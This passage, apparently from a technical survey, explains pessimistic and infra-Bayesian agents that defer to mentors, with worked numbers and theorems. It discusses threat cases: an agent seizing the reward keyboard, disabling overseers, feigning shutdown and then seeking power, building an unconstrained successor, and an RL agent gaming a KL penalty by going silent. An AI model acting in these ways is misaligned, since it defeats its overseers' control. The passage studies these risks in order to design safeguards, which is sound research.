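The designer does not have to define E or even think of it in advance, but μ_E has to be on the agent's list. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that a program can compute within chosen limits on time and memory. A program for μ_E has to simulate μ and check at every step whether E has happened, so the check must also fit within the limits. For example, if the limits allow any polynomial running time, the list includes μ_E for every event E that a program can check in polynomial time.

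The theorem gives each event its own β. No single β below 1 covers all events, because there are infinitely many punishing models and their weights cannot add up to more than 1. With 1 − β at 5 in 10 million, fewer than two million models can have a prior weight above that level, and the bound is useful only for the events whose models are among them. Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit needed to describe an event halves c_E. An event that needs about ten bits has the c_E of 0.001 used in the example. An event that needs 100 bits has a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰, and with the same w(μ) and failure allowance, 1 − β must be about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. A β so close to 1 may leave the agent deferring to its mentor throughout any practical lifetime.

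Cohen and Hutter derive two further results from the theorem. First, if the agent can check within the limits whether it has taken an action that the mentor had no chance of taking, the probability that it ever takes such an action goes to 0 as β approaches 1. Second, while μ_E is in the set, no policy has a positive pessimistic value once it causes E, so the agent has nothing to gain from E as a means to later reward. The second result matters to researchers who worry that an agent might seize resources or disable its overseers because doing so would help with almost any goal.

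The protection against an event E lasts only while E is unprecedented. When the mentor causes E and rewards continue, the evidence refutes μ_E, and the agent may then cause E too. If a mentor once drives through a red light without harm, "driving through a red light" is no longer unprecedented. "Driving through a red light while someone is crossing" remains unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so the model in which it is punished has less weight. A trustworthy mentor therefore has to avoid actions that would set a bad precedent, even when they happen to do no harm.

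### The coin-flip mentor

Cohen and Hutter wondered whether an agent with β close to 1 would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and they found a counterexample. In it, a mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor's policy has a value of 0.75 at every step.

The performance result implies that, in the limit, the agent's policy has a value of at least 0.75 from every position. Alternating between heads and tails doesn't meet this bound. Its average reward is 0.75, but with γ = 0.9 its value is only about 0.737 whenever tails comes next, because discounting gives more weight to the lower reward that arrives first. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for every β, the long-run share of heads stays above one half. The agent outperforms its mentor, although the theorem doesn't show that it eventually chooses heads every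 time.

An observer who tests whether the coin is slightly biased towards heads will therefore, with probability 1, eventually become 99% certain that it isn't fair. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain. Cohen and Hutter present this as an example of a missing safety guarantee, though they add that one might be glad the agent notices that heads gives more reward.

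The example also shows that the safety theorem covers only the last step towards an event and leaves the agent free to take the steps before it. The theorem applies to the event "the observer becomes 99% certain", so at a high enough β the agent will probably not take the action that first causes it. Yet the event is bound to happen, so in most runs the toss that finally convinces the observer must be one of the mentor's. The agent's earlier choices have brought the tally to the point where one more head is enough. For a fire or a crash, a designer can apply the theorem to the wider event of an action that makes the disaster likely, but this event has a longer description and so needs a higher β.

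Outperforming the mentor matters because a good imitator could also match the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent would beat a human at many tasks. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to notice patterns that are 99% likely to be real given what they have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. But the worked example uses β = 0.9999995, which is far higher, so the arguments for usefulness and safety assume different values of β.

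### Tampering with the reward

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about agents that tamper with their own rewards. Suppose an operator watches an agent and types its rewards at a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard, while another predicts that it depends on how satisfied the operator is. Both models fit the data as long as the operator enters rewards honestly.

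Under the keyboard model, the best plan is to take over the keyboard. A plain Bayesian agent has a reason to try this, if only to find out which model is correct. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set values the takeover no higher than its value under the satisfaction model, which is presumably very low because seizing the keyboard would not please the operators.

With made-up numbers, suppose the keyboard model has weight 0.9 and the satisfaction model 0.1. Honest work is worth 0.8 under both. The takeover is irreversible, and is worth 1 under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. Its average value is 0.9, so the Bayesian agent takes over. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 includes both models, so it compares a worst case of 0 for the takeover with 0.8 for honest work, and keeps working. With β = 0.85 it includes only the keyboard model and takes over.

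This argument requires a much lower β than the safety theorem does, because it assumes that the harmless model has substantial weight. That assumption could easily fail, since a program that reads a number from a keyboard may be much shorter than one that represents human satisfaction. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 20 bits gives the shorter program about a million times the weight of the longer one. Cohen and Hutter advise readers to take the worrying half of the argument more seriously than the reassuring half, and they don't claim to have settled the matter.

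### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models already use a simpler safeguard. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning to earn more reward, penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this penalty would not restrain a very capable agent if the base model is a Bayesian imitator of the people it learned from.

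The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose an observer watches the new policy act and tries to tell whether it or the base policy is choosing the actions. The divergence is the average evidence the observer gains for the correct answer. A nat is a unit of evidence corresponding to odds of e to 1, so 10 nats correspond to odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the base policy gives an action probability 0, any policy that might take that action has infinite divergence from the base policy. A limit on divergence from a trusted person would therefore rule out everything that person would never do.

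An imitation of the demonstrator doesn't have this property. A Bayesian imitator averages over many models of the demonstrator. It is uncertain what the demonstrator would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. A policy can therefore stay close to the imitator while being infinitely far from the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues use a construction much like μ_E in their main theorem. For each model of the demonstrator, they define a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event E and then pursues nearly maximal reward. The twin's program is longer by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a few other details. If this comes to 20 bits, the twin has at least about a millionth of the original's weight, and data from before E cannot lower that ratio. After E, an agent can switch to the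 twin's behaviour for a one-time penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, however long it continues.

The two constructions have opposite effects because the agents combine their models differently. The pessimistic agent takes the minimum over its models, so it rules out an action if even one model predicts disaster. The imitator averages its models, so it gives some probability to any action that at least one model does, and an optimiser can then exploit that probability.

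More training data would help very little. The agent only has to wait for a simple event that has never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

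Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A classifier scored how positive each reply was, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and the teacher's silence left room for many such replies. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the unmodified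 base model the better teacher 88.7% of the time against the 20-nat agent and 84.7% of the time against the 10-nat agent.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly stayed silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can be enough to cause a lasting switch to some simple behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator.

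To fix this, they make the imitator pessimistic too, using a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives left 0.4 and right 0.6. The imitator goes left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.3. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability of 0.3.

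As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. The designer controls the set through a threshold α, roughly the share of posterior weight a model needs to stay in. For the true model to stay in the set forever with probability 1 − δ, α has to be below δ times that model's prior weight. With a prior weight of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005, which is a thousand times looser than the limit for the reward-seeking agent. The factor c_E no longer appears because the set has to keep only the true model, and not a punishing twin as well.

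One drawback is that the agent sometimes refuses to act and needs a person to take over. Its requests for help become rare, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how far the agent can surpass it, and Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

Like the reward-seeking agent, the pessimistic imitator is intractable. Both need good estimates of uncertainty. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) offers a faster method for Gaussian processes, one kind of statistical model. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the naive method's grows with the cube of that amount. For language models, Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might stand in for the set of plausible models. They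 are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

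## The single-prior view: pessimism without a set of priors

Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious because it takes a minimum over a set of world-models. Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from a single prior and ordinary expected value. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes world-models in which rewards fall as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer picks.

Golden handcuffs are pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave. Suppose an agent has earned 0.5 per step for a long time and expects this to continue. An untried action can improve its value by at most 0.5. If the action has probability q of bringing −L forever, its value is at most

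(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − q(L + 1),

which is below 0.5 whenever q exceeds 0.5/(L + 1). With L = 1,000,000, a probability of 5 in 10 million is enough to deter the agent. Cohen and Hutter's agent needed β = 0.9999995 to take account of models with so little weight.

Like the −1,000 that Harsanyi's traveller could assign to death, −L still leaves a threshold: if q is low enough, the agent goes ahead.

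Only world-models that predict −L can deter the agent. In the room with one door, an agent that considers only the two original environments still enters if p is above 0.5. If the agent also gives a weight of one in a million to a third environment, in which the door leads to −1,000,000 per step, the average value of entering falls by about 1. The agent then stays in the room even if it is otherwise sure of the good outcome.

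Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a designer could get the same effect by leaving the prior's range at 0 to 1 and squeezing the true rewards into a narrow band at the top. For L = 999, the band would run from 0.999 to 1.

### When the mentors take over

A new agent has not yet learned that its rewards stay above 0, and an experienced agent may still reach a situation it can't judge. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore give the agent one or more mentors.

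At each step, the agent computes the highest expected value of any policy under its current beliefs. If this value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Because true rewards are never negative, a value this low means the agent believes there is a real chance of disaster whatever it does.

The mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and lets it act for the next ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the probability at step 1,000 is 1 in 10, and the mentor then acts for about 115 steps. These periods lengthen over time because a mentor's strategy might produce reward only after a long delay. At all other times the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

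A mentor only has to know something safe to do. This is less demanding than an earlier scheme that Ebtekar and Cohen cite, in which a human overseer had to recognise and block each catastrophic action.

### Moments that a short program can pick out

The override protects the agent in a new situation only if the prior assigns enough probability to disaster there. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the prior does this whenever a short program can identify the moment.

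*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the underlying idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit number 5,000" needs about 12 bits for the number, and a later exit needs more. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver who reaches that exit can't yet know that the bridge comes next.

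The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts exactly at that moment. The first time an agent opens a certain valve has a low stopping complexity if a short program can recognise the valve opening. An uneventful moment in a long routine may have no shorter description than its step number, which takes about 20 bits for most of the first million steps. Each program halts at most once on a given history, and there are fewer than 1,024 programs shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than 1,024 moments in that history have a stopping complexity below 10 bits.

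Suppose that a short program q halts at the present moment. For every world-model that fits the history so far, the prior also contains a twin that copies it until q halts and then gives −L at every step. As with μ_E in Cohen and Hutter's proof, the history provides no evidence against the twin. The twin's program is longer than the original's by the length of q plus a fixed number of bits for joining the two programs.

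Suppose q takes 8 bits and the joining instruction takes 10. The agent must then assign a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁸, or about 4 in a million, to receiving −L forever. With L = 1,000,000, the value of every policy is at most about 1 − 3.8 = −2.8, and the mentor takes over. If q takes 12 bits, the probability may be as low as 0.24 in a million. The upper bound on the value is then 0.76, which is not low enough to force the mentor to take over.

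Averaging helps because an expected value sums over the twins of all the models, whereas the 2020 guarantee relied only on the true environment's twin. Together, the twins hold a fixed share of the posterior, no matter what the true environment is or how complex it is. This part of the proof doesn't use realizability.

### Events the agent never causes first

The safety corollary applies this to events. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that can decide, for any history, whether the event E has just happened. If

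L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the optimising policy never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. Only a mentor can do that. The constant C depends on the universal machine, but not on E, L or the history. The corollary holds on every history, whereas Cohen and Hutter's theorem leaves some probability of failure.

Ebtekar and Cohen do not estimate C, although its value matters a great deal in practice. If C were 15, the corollary would require L to be about 34 million to cover an event that takes ten bits to describe. With L = 1,000,000, it would cover only events that take 4 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the L required, so a 100-bit event would require L of about 4 × 10³⁴.

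The protection weakens gradually as an event becomes familiar. If the optimising policy makes E happen for the nth time, then

n log²(n + 1) > L × 2^(−K(E) − C),

with the logarithm taken to base 2. A program that stops at the nth occurrence has to contain the number n, so later occurrences take longer to describe and look less novel. If L is exactly at the minimum, the agent may cause E itself as soon as a mentor has done so once. If L is a thousand times the minimum, only a mentor can cause any of the first 36 occurrences. While one safe drive through a red light ends the 2020 agent's protection against that event, a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large L would need to see many before it copied them.

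When E does happen, the low forecast also makes the agent hand control to a mentor immediately, and the mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down. If the mentors are short programs, a designer can define E as "an action that no mentor would ever take", and the agent then never takes such an action. Human mentors are not short programs, so this version would need an enormous L for them.

The guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that other policies created. The agent gives up harmless novelties along with harmful ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover the danger that the agent builds a successor without these constraints, which a mentor who takes control of the original might be unable to stop.

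Ebtekar and Cohen compare their Golden Handcuffs agent with an older shutdown-button proposal, in which the agent plans as if the button did nothing. Such an agent has no direct reason to guard the button. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it, it may pretend to shut down when they press it, then seek power to avoid losing reward that way again. The Golden Handcuffs agent likewise plans as if it would never yield to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own forecast triggers the override, but they don't prove this.

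### What the mentors cost

The capability theorem measures regret against the mentors instead of the best possible policy. At each step, it compares the value of the agent's policy with that of the best mentor's policy from the same position, leaving out mentors that the agent rarely picks. Among the first T steps, the expected number at which the agent falls short by more than a given margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any positive ε. Ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. Like the 2020 performance result, this theorem does not show that the agent avoids traps.

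The theorem's constants are very large. It bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, each of which is at most 1, so the sum over T steps can't exceed T for any agent. With L = 1,000,000, γ = 0.99, a single mentor and a true environment whose prior weight w satisfies ln(1/w) = 14, the bound is above T until about step 2 × 10⁴¹, so it guarantees nothing before then.

Exploration takes up much of the agent's early steps. At step one million, with γ = 0.99, the agent has a 1 in 100 chance per step of starting a stretch in which a mentor acts, and each stretch lasts about 230 steps. Mentors therefore still act about 70% of the time. That share falls to about 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion.

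Safety overrides come on top of this. Their expected number over the agent's whole life is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

The proof bounds the total probability that the agent mistakenly gives to a negative reward on the next step. Each time the reward turns out not to be negative, the evidence shifts towards models without negative rewards, so these probabilities add up to at most ln(1/w) in expectation. An override requires a forecast of −1. Since no reward is below −L, the agent must then give negative rewards a probability of at least 1/L, averaged over the future with the discount weights, which explains the factor L. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent can forecast a negative reward at the same future step many times before reaching it.

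With the same numbers, the bound is 1,000,000 × 100 × 14, or 1.4 billion overrides. At one step per second, that many overrides would take 44 years. The value of 14 for ln(1/w) is also optimistically low, since it corresponds to an environment that a program of about 20 bits can describe. Each further bit adds about 69 million overrides to the bound.

This is an upper limit, reached only if the agent's pessimism always stays just strong enough to trigger an override, and the true number could be far smaller. The safety theorem guarantees very few of these overrides. With a ten-bit joining instruction and L = 1,000,000, it guarantees one only at moments when the chance that a random program halts is above about 0.002. These chances add up to less than 1 over a history, so there are fewer than 500 such moments.

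The proof also depends on the discount factor. With a simplicity prior, an agent's confidence that all its future rewards will be non-negative may grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future grows much faster, and discounting makes the near future decisive. The expected number of overrides is therefore finite, although the random stretches with mentors keep recurring forever.

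The two theorems remove the weaknesses that Ebtekar and Cohen found in the 2020 design: the single mentor, the missing convergence rate and the dependence on the environment's complexity. Their agent is also simpler, with two triggers in place of the sampling test. But it is less practical in one respect, because the Golden Handcuffs proof uses a prior that no computer can evaluate exactly. A designer could add Cohen and Hutter's limits on time and memory, but the agent would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which seem to favour simple explanations much as the prior does, could approximate it. They say that experiments will have to show whether any L is both safe and useful.

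### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

The Golden Handcuffs agent's averaging and the 2020 agent's minimum sometimes give the same value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows this using a property of AIXI's prior. The prior includes every program that could generate observations, and some of these programs halt or get stuck in a loop and never produce another observation. No algorithm can find and remove them all, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, which makes the prior a semimeasure.

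Suppose the agent is about to make its last observation, of a lamp that turns green or blue. The semimeasure assigns 0.6 to green and 0.3 to blue, and the remaining 0.1 is the weight of programs that produce nothing. Green is worth 1 to the agent and blue 0.5.

On the usual reading, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies before seeing the lamp. The designer must then assign a value to death. If that value is 0, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75.

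Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to read the missing 0.1 as total ignorance. On this reading, some models have stopped making predictions, but the lamp will still turn one colour or the other. The agent then has a credal set in which green has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and blue has the rest. The expected value is lowest when all the missing probability goes to blue, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

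The Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, gives this minimum without a search through the set. It adds up, over all levels of utility, the guaranteed probability under the semimeasure of reaching at least that level. The agent is certain to get at least 0.5 and has a guaranteed probability of 0.6 of reaching any higher level up to 1, so the integral is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

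If blue is worth 0 instead of 0.5, both readings give 0.6. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always agree for discounted rewards if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. Dying and receiving nothing more is then worth as much as the worst possible continuation. The standard value function for AIXI, which counts the rewards received up to the break, is therefore a worst-case value over a credal set.

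The agreement fails when the lowest possible reward is above 0, and the worst-case agent can then take a risk that the other agent avoids. In an example from the paper, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the payment. The steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if the ending means death, so the agent should avoid action 2. If the ending means ignorance, the worst continuation pays 1 per step, because no lower reward exists. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the maximin rule recommends it.

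Ebtekar and Cohen describe a variant of their agent in which all modelled rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a missing reward counts as −L. They identify the resulting value as a Choquet integral of the kind Wyeth and Hutter study. It can be computed as an average under one prior, with missing rewards valued at −L, or as a minimum over a credal set in which the missing probability may go to a hell with reward −L. The choice of −L matters more than the choice between averaging and minimising, because a worst case can be no worse than the worst outcome the agent considers possible.

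Wyeth and Hutter show that each of their Choquet integrals equals an ordinary expected value in which a history that breaks off gets the utility of its worst continuation. The converse does not hold, because a designer who interprets the break as death may give it any utility, and some choices produce an expected value that equals no such integral. For example, if rewards can be negative and death counts as 0, dying is better than the worst continuation. Earlier research found that agents with only negative rewards may seek their own death.

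The worst-case reading has a mathematical advantage because, under mild conditions on the utility function, it lets a program approximate the values from below as closely as one likes. This may be impossible if broken histories receive some other utility. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as one line of evidence that pessimism under ignorance may be natural, and says its implications for rationality need further study.

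Wyeth and Hutter write, however, that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead ignore the models that have stopped making predictions and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, as Ray Solomonoff, the founder of this approach to prediction, proposed. Green would then have probability 2/3 and blue 1/3, and the lamp would be worth about 0.83.

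## The infra-Bayesian view: assume the worst only about what cannot be modelled

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require the true environment to be on the agent's list of world-models, and so does Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on regret against the mentors. Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism for agents that cannot meet this requirement. Kosoy said on episode 14 of AXRP (2022) that reinforcement learning researchers had seldom studied this case.

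### A world too complex to be a hypothesis

Aryal and colleagues object to realizability because the world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex. This objection applies even to AIXI. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so the environments it considers do not include a world containing a second AIXI.

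Sometimes a wrong hypothesis is good enough. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent that thinks it is watching a coin with some fixed bias, and initially treats all biases as equally likely. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the results actually alternate between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which is the correct frequency of heads even though the agent never learns the pattern.

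Now suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After ten runs the agent has seen 682 tails in 1,023 flips and gives tails a probability of about 0.67. The next 1,024 flips are all heads. At the end of every run, the agent gives the higher probability to the wrong side, however much data it has.

The agent can do even worse when something in the environment predicts its behaviour. In another example from the same work, a skilled predictor called Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. The answer to each has a 50% chance of being yes. The agent may decline to answer, or it may answer and win 1.1 if right and lose 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth, and expects to gain 0.05 by answering. But Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise,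 Omega can pick a question that he will get wrong, so his real expected result is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian agent, assigns no probabilities to how Omega chooses. Her credal set includes every way Omega might choose, and whatever she plans to answer, at least one of them gives her an expected loss. She therefore declines and gets 0. Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by supposing that the truth depends on his answer.

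### Laws and the decision rule

A law restricts some features of the environment and leaves the rest open, so many environments can satisfy it. For example, the law "every even-numbered bit is 0" can be true of a sequence of bits even if the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model.

Suppose an agent can either guess each bit before seeing it or pass. The reward is 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong guess, and 0.6 for passing. Under the even-bit law, the agent can safely guess 0 on even steps. On odd steps any fixed guess might be wrong, so passing has the best worst case. Over a long life, this policy earns an average reward of about (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 per step, whatever the odd bits are.

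Suppose the agent is unsure of the even-bit law and also considers an empty law that allows any sequence. With γ = 0.999, four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Lowest value, even-bit law | Lowest value, empty law | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Always guess 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Guess 0 on even steps, pass on odd ones | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
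| The same, but always pass after the first wrong guess | 0.80 | just under 0.60 | 0.70 |

The last column applies the infra-Bayesian decision rule. The agent has a prior that gives each law Λ a weight w(Λ), and it chooses the policy π with the highest

Σ w(Λ) × (lowest value of π in any environment that satisfies Λ).

The infra-Bayesian rule averages over laws like a Bayesian and takes the worst case only within each law. It picks the Bayes-optimal policy if every law allows just one environment, and it is the plain maximin rule if there is only one law. As Kosoy puts it, the agent assumes the worst only about what is unknowable as well as unknown. A law under which every policy has the same worst case adds the same amount to every policy's total, so it does not affect the choice.

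The fourth policy shows how such an agent learns. It tests the even-bit law and gives up after one failure, losing 0.6 on a single step. This policy beats always passing if the even-bit law has a weight above about 0.003. The threshold is even lower for an agent with a longer life, so the exact prior hardly matters.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a broader kind of law for environments that react to the agent. The environment has hidden states, and at each step the distribution of the next state must lie in a credal set that depends on the current state and the agent's action. Murphy, the literature's name for the imaginary opponent who picks from these sets, knows the agent's whole policy and can plan ahead. He may treat the agent well for a while so that it learns something he can later exploit, and a policy has to hold up against this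 deception too.

### Updating so that earlier plans still hold

An agent can abandon a good plan if it updates its credal set in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then taking the worst case again. Kosoy and Appel illustrate the problem with an agent that sees the result of a fair coin flip before calling "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for calling what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it calls, but if the coin shows heads it gets 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads.

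| Plan | First environment | Second environment | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always call tails | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers the plan of always calling tails. If the coin then lands heads, updating the two environments separately changes nothing, because both gave heads a probability of 0.5. Calling heads now yields 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and calling tails yields the reverse. Both calls have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

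The plan was better because of what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails, so Kosoy and Appel record that value. After an observation, each distribution becomes a pair. The first part is an unnormalised measure, which keeps the original probabilities of everything consistent with the observation without rescaling them to add up to 1. The second part is the value the agent expected to collect in the cases that did not occur.

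Under the plan, the agent would have called tails on tails. This was worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. Calling heads now has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the first environment and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in the second. Calling tails has 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in the first and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in the second. The lowest totals are 0.25 and 0.5, just as they were before the toss, so the agent calls tails as planned. (The comparison leaves out policies that randomise. The theory usually treats a random device as part of the environment, where something else might tamper with it.)

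The pairs also record how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Suppose one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, and the agent would have earned 0.6 if the observation had not occurred. The recorded values are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The agent chooses between an action that pays 1 only if the first distribution is right and an action that pays 1 only if the second is right. Adding the recorded values to the expected payoffs gives totals of 0.8 and 0.594 for the first action, and 0.3 and 0.604 for the second. The agent takes the first action because its lowest total is higher, and this is the action that pays if the better predictor is right. Without the recorded values, both actions would have a worst case of 0.

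*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that this update is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in different mathematical terms. A Bayesian can update its beliefs before choosing its goals, but an infra-Bayesian cannot, because its update uses the value of the cases that did not occur. That value depends on its goals and on what it would have done in those cases.

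### What the worst case guarantees

Kosoy uses the worst case mainly because it leads to a guarantee. In infra-Bayesian theory, a policy's regret under a law is the gap between its worst-case value and the best worst-case value that any policy could achieve. A class of laws is learnable in the same sense as a class of environments, except that this regret replaces the ordinary one.

Suppose an agent has learned such a class well enough that its regret is below 0.01 under every law. For any law that is true of the real environment, let V be the best worst-case value under it. The agent's own worst case under that law is then above V − 0.01. The real environment satisfies the law, so the agent's actual value is also above V − 0.01. This holds for every true law, so the agent earns at least roughly the highest V among them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision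 Making*, use this to argue that a learner built for adversaries will still take advantage of an environment that isn't hostile.

In the guessing game, suppose the even bits are all 0, and each odd bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.9 that varies in a way the agent cannot model. The empty law guarantees 0.6, and the even-bit law guarantees 0.8. A third law, which adds the 0.9 bound to the even-bit law, guarantees 0.95. All three are true, so an agent that has learned them eventually earns about 0.95 or more, even though none of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. An agent that assumed the best about whatever a law leaves open would have no such guarantee. With only the even-bit law, it would guess on odd steps in the hope of earning 1 and might get 0 every time.

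A law can also protect an agent against patterns it cannot describe. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example based on the square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square above 1. Suppose the environment shows a 1 on square-free steps and a 0 on all others, and the agent incurs a loss of 1 each time it sees a 1. The agent can also take a useless action that adds a loss of c. Its policy might take this action for as long as the bits follow the square-free pattern. An agent that has learned every environment with finitely many states could still have this flaw, because the pattern has a vanishingly small probability in all of those environments.

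Now add the law that every step divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0. If the agent avoids the useless action, Murphy's best option under this law is to show a 1 on all other steps, so the agent loses 2/3, or about 0.667, per step. The square-free pattern also satisfies the law, and it shows a 1 on about 0.608 of the steps. An agent with the flawed policy would lose about 0.608 + c per step on that pattern. This exceeds 0.667 if c is above 0.059, in which case the flawed policy has lasting regret under the law, and an agent that has learned the law cannot have the flaw.

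A Bayesian with a rich enough prior can get part of this benefit. The same work describes a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor with a simplicity prior over all programs. If every even bit is 0, the predictor's probability for each even 0 approaches 1, whatever the odd bits are, even if no program could compute them. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane left open whether this still works when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. Their theorem also covers only prediction, where the agent's choices don't affect what happens next.

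The infra-Bayesian guarantee can be weak in practice because it depends on having true and informative laws. An agent whose only true law is the empty one has a floor of 0.6 in the guessing game, but would have no useful floor in most real tasks. The guarantee also does not cover everything the agent might do above the floor. In one of the work's examples, after some unexplained good luck, an agent keeps touching a stove it knows to be hot.

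### Three sets of regret bounds

The guarantee so far applies in the limit as the agent's lifetime grows without bound. Kosoy and two co-authors have worked out how fast agents can learn, mostly in bandit problems, where the agent chooses from the same set of actions in every round.

In Kosoy's 2024 thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each lever has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. After the agent picks a lever, an adversary picks a distribution from that lever's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The agent's regret over T rounds is T times the best lever's worst-case value, minus the total reward the agent collects. The regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as √T for a family of problems that extends ordinary linear bandits, in which a lever's average reward is a linear function of its features. Ignoring constants, that is a regret of about 1,000 over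 a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

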